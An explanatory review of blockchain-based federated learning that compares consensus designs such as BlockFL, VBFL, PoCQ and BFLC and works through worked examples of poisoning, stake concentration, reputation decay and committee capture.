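# Blockchain consensus for federated learning: stake, committees, rewards and remaining security gaps

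## What does a blockchain replace in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A central server combines the updates into a better shared model and sends that model out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, whose data is private and plentiful.

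Everyone in this arrangement has to trust the server. Since about 2018, researchers have designed systems that move its work to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and none controls alone. The designs differ mainly in who writes the record, who judges the updates and how participants are rewarded for honest work.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the shared parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the participants (a tenth of them in most of McMahan and colleagues' experiments) and sends each one $w_t$. Participant $k$, who has $n_k$ training examples, then runs gradient descent on them: many small adjustments to the parameters, each of which reduces the model's error on a batch of examples. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and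 returns it. The server takes an average, weighted by how many examples each participant has:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples across the participants in that round. Adding the weighted average of the updates $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ to the old model gives the same result.

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0. Hospital A has 100 patient records and trains the parameter to 2.6. Hospital B has 300 and gets 2.2. Hospital C has 600 and gets 1.9. Their updates are +0.6, +0.2 and −0.1, and their weights, which are their shares of the records, are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.06, so the new shared parameter is 2.06. A real model requires this sum for every parameter, and the larger of McMahan and colleagues' two networks for reading handwritten digits had 1,663,370.

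The hospitals in the example disagree even about the direction of the change, though nobody has cheated. Hospital A may treat older patients, for instance. Such data is usually called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that its distribution differs between participants, so honest updates differ too. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting 60,000 images of digits by label and dealing them out so that most of the 100 participants saw only two digits. In one typical setting, the network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when they shuffled the images first. Training still worked, but such a system is harder to police because an unusual update is not in itself a sign of cheating.

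### What the server does, and how it goes wrong

The server chooses the participants, combines their updates and publishes the new model. It can also check the updates and pay participants who expect something in return, but plain federated averaging does neither. McMahan and colleagues exclude participants who send corrupted updates from the scope of their paper, and they acknowledge that the method still requires some trust in the server.

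If the server breaks down, training stops for everyone. Wang and Hu (2021), in *Blockchain-based Federated Learning*, call this the single point of failure and include dishonest aggregation under the same term. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, mention that a server can favour some participants over others, damage the model on purpose or extract private data from the updates. For example, if a simple model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*, add that participants may fear the server will miscount their contributions and so cut their rewards. Participants have little means of checking, since Hospital B, for example, knows its own update and the final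 2.06 but cannot redo the sum without the updates of A and C.

Participants can cheat too. Poisoning means sending corrupted updates to damage the shared model or to plant hidden behaviour in it. If hospital A sends +10 instead of +0.6, the shared parameter rises to 3.0, although A holds only a tenth of the data. A can also send its true update but lie about how many records it holds. If it claims 9,000, its weight rises to 0.91 and the shared parameter becomes 2.55, almost exactly the value A wanted. Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* that plain federated learning on handwritten digits collapsed when 3 of 20 devices added random noise to their models. Planted behaviour is harder to notice than such a collapse, since the model can keep its normal accuracy and misbehave only on inputs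 the attacker has chosen.

Free-riding means collecting the model or the reward without doing the training. A free-rider could add a little noise to the old model and return it as an update, or submit nothing if the model is open to all members. Payment is the obvious remedy, but it also gives people a reason to fake work. Wang and Hu count the lack of payment among the main weaknesses of ordinary federated learning, because participants use computing power and get nothing for it.

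### How a blockchain reaches agreement

A ledger is a list of transactions that users can add to but cannot rewrite undetected. A blockchain is a ledger stored in blocks, with a copy on each of many computers, called nodes. Each block contains a hash of the previous block's header. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Blockchain Technology Overview* that altering an old block changes its hash and breaks the link to every later block, so the other nodes detect and reject the change. Anyone can join a permissionless blockchain, while a permissioned one admits only approved members. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, notes that this choice largely determines how the nodes reach agreement, since open networks need mechanisms that work among strangers.

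A smart contract is a program that users deploy on the ledger. The nodes all run it and must get the same output from the same input. It can therefore compute a weighted average or release a payment with no one in charge. It cannot fetch outside information, so someone has to supply it.

The nodes still have to agree on which block comes next and who produces it. One vote per account would not work in an open network, because an attacker can easily create thousands of accounts (a Sybil attack). Proof-of-work ties influence to computing power. Candidates race to solve a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve but only one calculation to check. In Yaga and colleagues' example, a computer searched for a number that, when attached to the word "blockchain", gave a hash with six leading zeros. It needed 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds. Requiring a seventh zero raised this to 934,224,175 guesses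 and an hour and 18 minutes.

Proof-of-stake, also called proof-of-equity, ties influence to stake, which in a cryptocurrency is usually currency that the holder has bought and locked up. In the simplest version, the network picks the block producer at random in proportion to stake, with no puzzle to solve, so a holder of 42% of the stake is picked 42% of the time. Some networks also take part or all of the deposit after misconduct, which is called slashing. Several designs for federated learning instead let participants earn stake through past contributions, which changes what an attacker has to do to get it.

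Byzantine voting uses neither the race nor the draw. (Byzantine nodes are ones that may behave in any way, including lying.) In the best-known protocol, practical Byzantine fault tolerance, a leader proposes a block and the nodes go through three phases. According to Cai and colleagues, each phase needs votes from more than two-thirds of the nodes. The protocol is safe as long as fewer than one-third of them are faulty. With ten nodes, for example, a block needs seven votes. Any two groups of seven share at least four nodes, so if at most three nodes are faulty, at least one honest node belongs to both groups, and an honest node does not vote for two conflicting blocks. The seven honest nodes can also approve a block if the three faulty ones stop responding. With four faulty nodes, both guarantees fail, because the overlap might consist entirely of faulty nodes and the six honest nodes cannot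 reach seven votes on their own.

Many designs also need to choose a small group at random without a server. They can use a verifiable random function, which works like a lottery whose winners can prove they won. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, specifies such functions for use on the internet. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the output, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Each participant uses its own key to apply the function to the same public input, such as the round number combined with a random value from the previous block. If outputs in the lowest 5% of the range win, a network of 200 will have about ten winners, each of whom publishes an output and a proof. Participants cannot redraw, because the key and the input fix the output. No one else can tell who has won until the winners publish their proofs, so an attacker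 does not know in advance whom to bribe. The lottery needs a barrier against Sybil attacks, either a list of members or chances of winning proportional to stake, and participants must commit to their keys before the random value is known. The proof shows only that a participant was selected, not that it will act honestly.

### Agreement and validity

Suppose the three hospitals use a blockchain, and A signs and submits its poisoned update of +10. The nodes check that the signature matches A's key, that the file has the right format and that A has not already submitted in this round. All the checks pass. The block producer includes the update, more than two-thirds of the nodes vote for the block, a smart contract computes the average, and every copy of the ledger now gives the shared parameter as 3.0. The model is ruined even though no part of the blockchain malfunctioned and the nodes agree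 on what A sent and on the arithmetic that followed.

Consensus makes everyone agree on what was recorded, but it does not show that a recorded update is good. Yaga and colleagues discuss this more generally as the oracle problem. A blockchain can hold input from people or sensors in the outside world, but there may be no way to determine from within the blockchain whether that input is true. In federated learning, whatever happened on A's computer is outside the blockchain, so the same problem applies to A's update.

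The one-third limit on Byzantine voting applies to nodes that vote on blocks. It does not imply that training can survive poisoned updates from just under a third of the participants. Hospital A did its damage with a tenth of the data, and could have done so even if every voter was honest.

A smart contract could stop the +10 by refusing any update above a certain size. A would then send a smaller update, or one of normal size with hidden behaviour in it. Someone has to run the model on test data to find out whether an update helps, and the participants hold that data. Most of the designs therefore appoint some participants as validators, who score or vote on other participants' updates, often using their own data. The ledger records these votes too, but it doesn't check whether they are fair, so it records a vote against an honest update, known as bad-mouthing, in the same way as a fair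 vote.

The ledger still permanently links a bad update to the participant that signed it, so others can penalise that participant later if they find out. If the updates themselves are available, any node can also redo the average, so a dishonest aggregator cannot pass off a false result. How much a blockchain takes over therefore varies from job to job.

| The server's job | What takes over on a blockchain | What agreement leaves open |
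|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | A fixed rule in a smart contract, or a verifiable lottery | Whether the winners are honest, or one owner under several names |
| Checking updates | Validators, whose votes go on the ledger | Whether the votes are right |
| Combining updates | An average that any node can recompute | Whether each update belonged in it |
| Publishing the model | A copy, or a hash of it, on every node | Who should be able to see it |
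| Paying | A smart contract with a public formula | Whether the score in the formula measures real work |

### BlockFL and the cost of proof-of-work

*Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed BlockFL, an early design in which devices train the model and miners run the blockchain. The miners can be some of the devices themselves or separate machines such as mobile base stations. In each round, a device trains its local model and uploads the update to a randomly chosen miner, along with the time the computation took. The miners exchange and check the updates, then race to solve a proof-of-work puzzle. The winner broadcasts a block containing all the updates. Every device downloads the block and computes the new shared model itself, so a faulty miner does not spoil the model for everyone.

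BlockFL pays devices in proportion to the number of examples they train on, which tempts them to exaggerate. To catch this, miners compare the claimed number with the computing time, which a protected area of an Intel processor is supposed to report truthfully. In the hospital example, this check would catch A claiming 9,000 records but miss A training for the right length of time on 100 records with false labels. The paper describes the miners as verifying updates, although they check only the amount of training. Kim and colleagues suggest that a better reward would also account for data quality.

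Most of the paper is about delay. Leaving aside the time to download the block and compute the new model, they approximate the expected length of a round as

$$\left(T_{\text{wait}} + \frac{1}{\lambda N_M}\right) e^{\lambda \sum T_{\text{bp}}}$$

where $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the time for gathering updates, $N_M$ the number of miners, $\lambda$ the rate at which each miner finds blocks, and $\sum T_{\text{bp}}$ the time a new block takes to reach each of the other miners, added up. The bracket is the time that one attempt takes. The exponential is the expected number of attempts, because two miners sometimes find blocks at nearly the same moment, so that different devices would build on different blocks. This is a fork, and BlockFL responds to it by starting the round again from the local training.

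In an illustrative case with ten miners, the wait is 0.05 seconds and a block takes half a second to reach each of the other nine miners. If each miner finds a block every 100 seconds on average, the round takes about 10.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the puzzle. If the puzzle is a hundred times easier, the round takes about 13.5 seconds, nearly all of it lost to forks. The round is shortest, at about 1.4 seconds, when each miner finds a block roughly every five seconds.

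In Kim and colleagues' simulations, BlockFL matched the accuracy of ordinary federated learning. Without faults, ten miners were slower than one. When each miner had a 5% chance of corrupting its results, ten miners could finish sooner, because devices attached to healthy miners made up for the damage. But the simulated model was tiny, with updates of 5 kilobits. An update for the digit-reading network above, at 32 bits per parameter, is about 53 megabits, roughly ten thousand times as large. A block with ten such updates would take more than eight minutes to send over the simulated radio channel. Forks would also become more common unless the puzzle were made much harder, which would lengthen the rounds further.

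Proof-of-work also uses energy, which phones and sensors have little of. Kim and colleagues' own simulations exclude miners whose batteries run low. In *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025) also object that this computation contributes nothing to training. Its security is doubtful in networks as small as twenty hospitals or a few hundred phones. Proof-of-work protects a ledger when honest nodes control most of the computing power, and Yaga and colleagues warn that an attacker could easily overpower a network with few nodes left.

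Later designers mostly abandoned proof-of-work. Chen and colleagues chose the block producer by stake, citing the delay of proof-of-work with many devices. Li and colleagues argued that consensus among all the nodes uses too many resources and assigned it to a small committee. Byzantine voting also favors small committees, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of voters, from roughly a hundred for ten nodes to a million for a thousand. Proof-of-stake avoids the electricity use and delay of proof-of-work, but Rangwala and colleagues point out that its ordinary form ignores the quality of participants' training, so a participant with a large stake and poor data could come to dominate the consensus.

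## How can stake decide whose block counts?

In 2021 Chen and colleagues tried to stop large stakes from outweighing good training with VBFL (validation-based blockchained federated learning), a system in which devices earn their stake, mainly by training, rather than buying it. In each round, the system picks a few candidates at random, and the one with the most stake produces the block. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a device with a long record of useful training is the least likely to sabotage the round.

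### One round of VBFL

VBFL randomly assigns each device one of three roles at the start of every round. Workers train, validators vote on the workers' updates, and miners collect the votes and each propose a block. The main experiments had 20 devices: 12 workers, 5 validators and 3 miners. Chen and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, evenly among the devices.

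A worker takes the latest shared model and trains it for five epochs (full passes through its own images). It then sends a random validator a signed message containing the new model and the reward it claims for the work. The validators forward these messages to one another, so all five can vote on all twelve models.

Chen and colleagues have each validator train the shared model for one epoch on its own data and test the result. The validator then votes against any worker whose model scores more than 0.08 (eight percentage points) lower. If the validator's own model scores 92%, for example, a worker's model with 88% passes and one with 80% fails. In an earlier version, validators compared the worker's model with the previous shared model and voted against any large drop in accuracy. This failed because the shared model averages the work of many devices, and its accuracy falls sharply as soon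 as a single device, even an honest one, trains it further on its own images. The validator's own training causes much the same drop, so the new benchmark accounts for it.

The miners share the votes they receive, and each miner puts the tallies, the models and everyone's claimed rewards into a candidate block. The miners exchange these blocks without having to solve a puzzle, and each accepts the one from the miner with the most stake. All the other devices download that block, average the models that received at least as many positive votes as negative ones, and add the recorded rewards to each device's stake.

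The choice of winner matters only when messages get lost or a miner cheats, for instance by recording votes that nobody cast. Otherwise the three candidate blocks have the same contents. A real network also needs a time limit, since miners can't wait forever for a block from the one with the most stake. Two miners that have received different blocks by the deadline may pick different winners, which forks the chain. Chen and colleagues found that forks were about as frequent as under proof-of-work, although blocks took less time to produce.

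### What each role earns

Let $r$ be one unit of reward, $e$ the number of epochs a worker trained for, $n$ the number of its training examples, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ the positive and negative votes on its model. The rewards for a round are

$$r_{\text{worker}} = \begin{cases} e \cdot n \cdot r & \text{if } N_+ \ge N_- \\ 0 & \text{if } N_+ < N_- \end{cases}$$

$$r_{\text{validator}} = (\text{worker signatures checked} + \text{votes cast}) \cdot r$$

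$$r_{\text{miner}} = (\text{validator messages checked}) \cdot r$$

In the experiments $r$ was 1, so an accepted worker earned 5 × 3,000 = 15,000 units. A validator earned 24 units for checking 12 signatures and casting 12 votes. A miner earned 60 units for checking one message for each of the 12 votes cast by each of the 5 validators.

The gap is deliberate, because Chen and colleagues regard checking as an obligation that keeps the system running. But it means checking hardly affects stake. A device that spends 12 rounds as an accepted worker and 8 as a miner earns 180,000 units from training and 480 from mining. A validator also earns the same 24 units whether its votes are right or wrong, so it could skip the epoch of training and vote at random.

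The bigger weakness in the worker's formula is that the worker itself supplies $e$ and $n$. The signature proves who sent the claim and the vote tests the model's accuracy, but neither shows how many epochs the worker ran or how many images it has. A worker that trains for five epochs but reports fifty can claim 150,000 units, as much as for ten honest rounds. BlockFL at least compared such claims with the computing time. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) objects that LBFL, a later design, also bases its scores on data sizes and epoch counts that are hard to verify.

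### The 2021 experiments

Three of the 20 devices were malicious and added random noise to their models whenever they were workers. Under this attack, plain federated learning fell to about 12% accuracy, while VBFL reached 87% over 100 rounds. With no malicious devices, both systems scored about ten points higher than VBFL did under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the malicious devices' images, 15% of the total, which the model never properly learned. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the other 17 devices still held 51,000 images, spread evenly over the ten digits. Some of the noisy models scored within the 0.08 limit and may have caused part of it.

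Chen and colleagues also counted how often a malicious device produced the block. This never happened in three runs with the stake rule. In two runs where miners raced to solve a proof-of-work puzzle instead, it happened in 6 rounds of one and 10 rounds of the other. The stake rule's result follows almost directly from its design, because validators rejected most of the noisy models, so the malicious devices earned almost no stake and lost to any honest miner. Once honest devices had more stake, a malicious device could win only if all three miners were malicious, which happens about once in 1,140 rounds when miners are drawn at random.

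The count also shows only who won. Malicious miners in these experiments did not tamper with their blocks, so the 6 and 10 rounds they won did no harm, and Chen and colleagues assumed that all signatures were valid. In one variant, malicious devices reversed their votes when serving as validators, and accuracy barely changed. But the three malicious devices could outvote the honest ones on a panel of five only if all three were on it, which happens about once in 114 rounds.

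The voting threshold is a more serious limitation. Chen and colleagues chose 0.08 from logs in which they already knew which devices were malicious, and they acknowledge that validators in a real network could not do this. They suggest that a validator could learn a threshold from its own past rounds as a worker, but did not test this. The data were also unusually favourable, because every device had a random, equal share of the training images and every validator tested models on the full MNIST test set. When Abed and colleagues ran VBFL on unevenly distributed data, almost no honest updates passed under the published setting.

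### Stake under the name of equity

No paper seems to define proof-of-equity separately from proof-of-stake, but some use "equity" to describe what stake measures. *A Quality-of-Service Compliance System using Federated Learning and Optimistic Rollups* (Gonçalves, Sathler and Villaca, 2023) describes proof-of-stake as a system in which each participant's "coinage" measures its equity. Coin age, as it is more often called, is the amount held multiplied by the time held, so someone who has held 50 coins for ten days (500 coin days) outranks someone who has held 100 coins for four days (400). *FBChain* (2023) likewise describes proof-of-stake as giving the right to record transactions to the node with the most stake, measured in coin days. In both accounts, more equity makes a participant more likely to produce the next block, but *FBChain* describes a strict ranking, whereas many cryptocurrencies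 hold a lottery.

Gonçalves and colleagues' own proposal, FLPoS (Federated Learning Proof of Stake), uses earned stake instead of coin age. Each validator trains for one epoch and accepts a participant's update if it differs from the validator's own result by at most 25%. The validators then average their results. The validator whose result is closest to the average earns a reward that adds to its stake, and the validator with the most stake produces the next block. Gonçalves and colleagues compare this stake to a ranking or a reputation.

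FLPoS had not yet run as designed when it was published. Its reward system did not work yet, so a central manager, which the blockchain was supposed to replace, produced all the blocks. The simulated network had twenty trainers and only two validators. The reward rule can't pick a winner between two validators, because two numbers are always equally far from their average. With more validators, the rule would reward agreement, so a colluding majority could set the average and collect the stake.

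### Richest, lottery or equal chances

Suppose four hospitals hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of stake, and each block earns its producer 10 more. They could let the hospital with the most stake produce every block, hold a lottery with chances proportional to stake, or give each hospital the same chance. Each cell of the table shows a hospital's chance of producing the next block, followed by its average share of all stake after 100 blocks.

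| Hospital | Starting stake | Richest wins | Proportional lottery | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100%, then 95% | 40%, then 40% | 25%, then 26% |
| B | 30 | 0%, then 3% | 30%, then 30% | 25%, then 25% |
| C | 20 | 0%, then 2% | 20%, then 20% | 25%, then 25% |
| D | 10 | 0%, then 1% | 10%, then 10% | 25%, then 24% |

If the participant with the most stake always wins, A produces every block and the others cannot catch up. A in effect becomes a new central server. Abed and colleagues reject the rule for this reason.

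VBFL reduces the richest miner's advantage by first drawing three miners at random and then choosing the richest of them. The richest of the 20 devices therefore wins 15% of the time, the second richest 13.4%, and the tenth 3.9%. The poorest two never win, because at least one richer miner is always drawn with them. The five richest devices together produce 60% of the blocks, compared with 25% if all devices had equal chances. The gap in stake widens mainly because of differences in data, since VBFL's mining rewards are small. A hospital with ten times as many records earns ten times as much stake in each accepted round and soon outranks every other device permanently, whether or not its records are any better.

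The effect of choosing block producers by coin age depends on whether the winner keeps its coin age. In a simulation in *PPBFL* (2024), the node with the most coin age always produced the block, yet after 50 rounds the nodes held similar amounts of stake. This is likely because a node's coin age resets to zero when it produces a block, as in some early proof-of-stake currencies, so every node gets a turn. When the simulation instead chose the node that finished training fastest, the nodes with the most computing power ended up with the most stake.

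Abed and colleagues use a lottery in their own system, PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality). Participant $i$ becomes the leader of the round, who combines the updates and writes the block, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n}$$

where $R_i$ is its reputation, a number between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over everyone eligible. A verifiable random function decides the draw. *Biscotti* (2018), an earlier design, assigns its roles in proportion to stake in a similar way.

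A proportional lottery keeps everyone's share constant on average, as the table shows, but in any single run shares can end up far from that average. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Rich Get Richer?*, give the example of a miner with 20% of the stake. It could receive 20% of the rewards every time, or have a 20% chance of receiving all of them and otherwise get nothing, and both are fair on average. They show that when winners add their rewards to their stake, early luck affects all later draws and its effect may never disappear.

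The effect grows with the size of the reward relative to the existing stake. In the example, A's long-run share averages 40% but typically lands between 25% and 55%. If each block paid 1 unit instead of 10, the range would narrow to between 35% and 45%. If each block paid 100 units, equal to the four hospitals' combined starting stake, A would often end up with nearly everything or nearly nothing. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, find that this concentration arises even when everyone follows the rules, and that small initial stakes and large rewards make it worse. A new federated learning network that pays its block producers in stake is likely to have both conditions.

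The lottery's design also affects whether a participant's chance of winning matches its stake. In one natural design, each participant draws a single random number and divides it by its stake, and the smallest result wins. If one participant has 20 units and another has 80, the smaller one wins only if its random number is less than a quarter of the other's. The probability of that is 12.5%, although it holds 20% of the stake. Huang and colleagues found this method in the cryptocurrency NXT and proved that it almost surely ends with one participant holding practically everything. Ethereum's version of proof-of-stake reduces the role of luck by paying most of the reward to all the participants who vote on blocks, in proportion to their stake. According to Huang and colleagues, the voters together receive about twenty times as much as the block producers.

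Equal chances avoid all this, but only if the network can verify who its members are. If hospital D can open nine extra accounts, it controls ten of the thirteen and wins 77% of the draws. In the lottery, splitting its 10 units over ten accounts would gain it nothing. Equal chances also ignore members' past behavior. Three malicious devices among 20 would still produce 15% of the blocks in the last round unless another rule excluded them.

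### Buying stake and earning it

Buying stake takes money, so it is a barrier to attackers who have little. *StakeDag* (2019) notes that acquiring 51% of a network's stake is generally much harder than renting the computing power to overwhelm a proof-of-work chain. If the stake is a locked deposit, the network can also slash it. But a rich attacker can buy influence on the first day without training anything. On Bittensor, a live network that pays for machine-learning work, anyone who buys enough of the token can do this.

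Requiring devices to earn stake through useful work stops an attacker who wants to join, do damage and leave, because earning it takes time that money alone does not shorten. It doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait, has a lot of data, or lies about how much data it has. In VBFL, stake protects only the choice of block producer. VBFL draws its validators at random from all devices regardless of stake, so an attacker with many new accounts could fill the voting panel immediately. VBFL therefore still needs a controlled list of members, even though its stake can't be bought.

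*PrivChain-AI leveraging blockchain and federated learning for private financial reporting* makes the chance of selection proportional to stake multiplied by reputation.

If hospital A in the table had a reputation of 0.2 and the other three had 1, A's chance would fall from 40% to 12%. An attacker gains little under this rule from money or good conduct alone, but one with both can still succeed. In a 20-node test, PrivChain-AI needed 135 to 175 messages per block, compared with 420 to 610 for practical Byzantine fault tolerance.

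Another remedy is to cap the stake that counts. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) counts a participant's stake only up to three times the average, so that no single node dominates. But one node can still hold most of the counted stake. Suppose one of 20 participants holds 90% of the stake and the others share the remaining 10%. The average is 5%, so the large holder's stake counts as 15%, which is 60% of the 25% that counts in total. If it can split its stake evenly over nine accounts, each account falls below the cap and its full 90% counts.

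### Behaving well first

Devices can attack a system based on earned stake by behaving honestly until they have enough of it. In VBFL, three colluding devices could train properly, collect 15,000 units of stake for each accepted round, and slightly overstate their epochs to move ahead of everyone else. Once they have the three largest stakes, one of them produces the block whenever at least one of them is a miner. This happens in 40% of rounds, compared with 15% if every device had an equal chance. The block producer can't forge votes if the other devices check the signatures, but it can leave out genuine votes or whole updates, and the others build the next shared model from its block alone.

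Chen and colleagues offer role switching as one safeguard because it stops the richest device from winning every round. It reduces the share of blocks that a single device can harm from 100% to 15%, but it does much less against a group, as the 40% figure shows.

Their other safeguard is the blacklist. If the validators reject a device's updates in six consecutive rounds, all the other devices stop accepting its messages. This works against devices that add noise every time, like the ones in the experiments, but an attacker could restart the count by sending a good update after five bad ones. Taken literally, the rule also requires the device to be a worker in all six rounds. With 12 workers among 20 devices, the chance of that is about 5% for any given six rounds. Above all, the blacklist applies only to workers, so a device that trains honestly and cheats only as a miner never gets a negative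 vote. VBFL also never takes stake away, so a device that turns malicious keeps its rank until the others blacklist it.

Decay deals with that last problem by making old conduct count for less. In PoCQ every participant starts with a reputation of 0.5, and after five warm-up rounds Abed and colleagues update it each round as

$$R \leftarrow 0.9R + 0.1\rho$$

where $\rho$ is +1 if the validators accepted the participant's update and −1 if they rejected it. The result always stays between 0 and 1. A participant that falls below 0.1 can't submit updates or vote for five rounds, and the suspension doubles with each repeat.

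An attacker with a reputation of 0.5 drops below 0.1 after three rejected updates in a row, while one that has first built its reputation up to nearly 1 does so after six. A long period of good behaviour therefore gives an attacker only three extra bad rounds. The upper limit of 1 on reputation, which VBFL's stake lacks, matters even more. In a network of 20 where everyone has behaved well for a long time, each participant's chance of becoming leader is 5%, and neither waiting longer nor exaggerating data raises it.

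An attacker can still adapt to the rule. If the validators reject every third update it sends, its reputation settles into a cycle between 0.26 and 0.40, and it is never suspended. It keeps roughly a third of an honest participant's chance of becoming leader. Suspension is also oddly generous, since a participant returns from it with a reputation of 0.5. A participant at 0.11 that behaves perfectly for five rounds reaches only 0.47, so a first suspension of five rounds leaves an offender slightly better off than honest work would have. Only the longer suspensions that follow make getting suspended a bad strategy.

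Decay penalizes only the misbehavior that validators notice. An attacker whose poisoned updates pass the vote gains reputation, and so does a participant that trains honestly but plans to cheat once it becomes leader.

*A Blockchain-based federated learning framework for secure aggregation and fair incentives* (2024) tested the build-up attack. Its reputation formula also gives 0.9 of the weight to the past, but it scores updates by quality and counts bad ones more heavily than good ones. A simulated node sent honest updates for five rounds, malicious ones from the sixth round, and honest ones again from the ninth. The node's reputation fell faster and recovered more slowly than under the comparison system, the committee design by Li and colleagues, which adds or subtracts fixed amounts. Penalties in the 2024 framework are also proportional to reputation, so a node that has built up a high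 reputation loses more if it cheats when judging other nodes' updates.

The paper underestimates colluders when it concludes that they are very unlikely to take over because they would all have to send good updates for a long time first, at great expense. In a system that pays for good updates, attackers earn the normal reward while they wait, so waiting costs them no more than it costs an honest participant. They lose the income they could have earned by staying honest afterwards. This may deter someone who joined for the money, but a competitor who wants the shared model to fail might accept that loss.

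None of these incentives affects an attacker who breaks into a device that its owner has run honestly for months. The attacker gains the device's stake or reputation without earning it, and the owner bears the penalty. Chen and colleagues mention this case as a reason for switching roles. Switching limits how often the compromised device can produce a block, and decay limits how long its reputation stays high after the break-in, provided the validators recognise its bad updates.

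## How are committees chosen, and how easily are they captured?

A lone block producer can leave out honest updates, as VBFL's miners can, so many designs give block production to a group. BFLC (blockchain-based federated learning with committee consensus), proposed by Li and colleagues in 2020, gives a committee almost all of the server's work. The members test the updates, write the blocks and combine the accepted updates into the next shared model, and the membership changes every round.

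### One round of BFLC

BFLC runs on a permissioned blockchain whose block 0 holds a model with random parameters. Devices outside the committee download the latest model, train it on their own data and send their updates to the committee. Each committee member applies each update to the model and measures its accuracy on the member's own data. The median accuracy becomes the update's score. Li and colleagues do not specify what score an update needs to qualify. The committee stores each qualifying update in its own block, along with the score and the sender's address. Once the chain has enough updates, say 99, a smart contract triggers the committee to average them and write the new model into block 100. A new committee then takes over for the next round.

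Committee members do not train during their term, so they test the updates on data that was not used to produce them. They also submit no updates that could be scored, so they cannot win a seat on the next committee.

With a median score, a dishonest minority can move the result only within the range of the honest members' scores. Suppose three honest members measure a poisoned update's accuracy at 10%, 11% and 12%, while two colluders report 95% and 97%. The median is 12%. If a third colluder replaces the member who measured 11% and reports 94%, the median jumps to 94%. Honest scores can vary widely when members hold different kinds of data, which gives a minority more influence. If the honest members score an unusual update at 40%, 70% and 85%, two colluders can pull its median down to 40% or push it up to 85%.

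The committee's main purpose is to reduce the work of checking updates. With $P$ trainers and $Q$ committee members, checking takes $P \times Q$ tests per round, compared with $(P+Q)^2$ if every active device checks every update. Li and colleagues simulated 900 devices, with 90 active and 40% of those on the committee. The 36 members checked updates from 54 trainers, so a round took 1,944 tests instead of 8,100. With five members and 85 trainers, it would take 425.

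Each test takes more computing resources as models grow. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory a validator needs to check all the updates to BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters. As the number of trainers grew, it rose from 18 to 170 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card has.

BFLC loses little accuracy in exchange. Li and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,550 users, whose data differ in amount and distribution. BFLC's accuracy was 89.3% to 90.0%, compared with 90.0% to 90.4% for ordinary federated learning and 91.3% for training on all the data in one place. Li and colleagues write that BFLC approaches ordinary federated learning as more devices take part, but their results don't really support this. The gap was 0.69 points with 10% of devices active, 0.24 with 40% and 0.64 with 50%.

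### Whom to elect

Li and colleagues discuss several election rules. Drawing members at random from the devices whose updates qualified lets the committee check updates against more kinds of data, but a disguised attacker has the same chance of selection as anyone else. Electing the top scorers makes it harder for an attacker to get a seat, but devices with unusual data rarely score well, so the committee's test data become less varied. A rule could also weigh other factors, such as connection speed, but this takes more computation.

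The size of the committee matters as much as the rule for electing it. When 36 of 54 trainers join the committee, election by score excludes only the bottom third. For their attack test, Li and colleagues reduced the committee to a fifth of the active devices, which left 18 seats for 72 trainers, so only the top quarter were elected.

Two of BFLC's designers later changed the rule. Che, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee*, score a trainer by how close its update is to the committee members' own updates:

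$$\text{score}_k = \frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert g_k - g_c \rVert^2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of members, $g_k$ is the trainer's update and $g_c$ is a member's. The score is the inverse of the average squared distance, so a trainer scores high when its update resembles the members' updates. The committee accepts the top scorers' updates but elects the next committee from the middle of the ranking. If the top scorers also became the next committee, each committee would choose the devices most like itself, and the first committee's data would permanently set the direction of training.

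In tests where 10% of the clients were malicious, this system beat four standard server-side methods for filtering updates. When nobody attacked, it did worse than ordinary federated learning because many clients with unusual data never got an update accepted. Che and colleagues also tried accepting the updates *least* like the committee's. This gave the best model when there was no attack, but did as badly as having no defence when there was one. Choosing the better rule therefore requires knowing whether the network is under attack.

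They also found that accuracy collapses when the committee or the number of attackers gets too large. The election rule, which picks the middle-ranked trainers for the next committee, explains much of this. Suppose 100 clients are active, with 40 on the committee and 60 training. The trainers ranked 11 to 50 form the next committee. If 10% of the trainers are malicious and rank last, none of them gets a seat. If 40% are malicious and still rank last, they fill ranks 37 to 60 and take 14 of the 40 seats. If half of the active clients sit on the committee, there are as many seats as trainers, so every trainer gets a seat regardless of rank.

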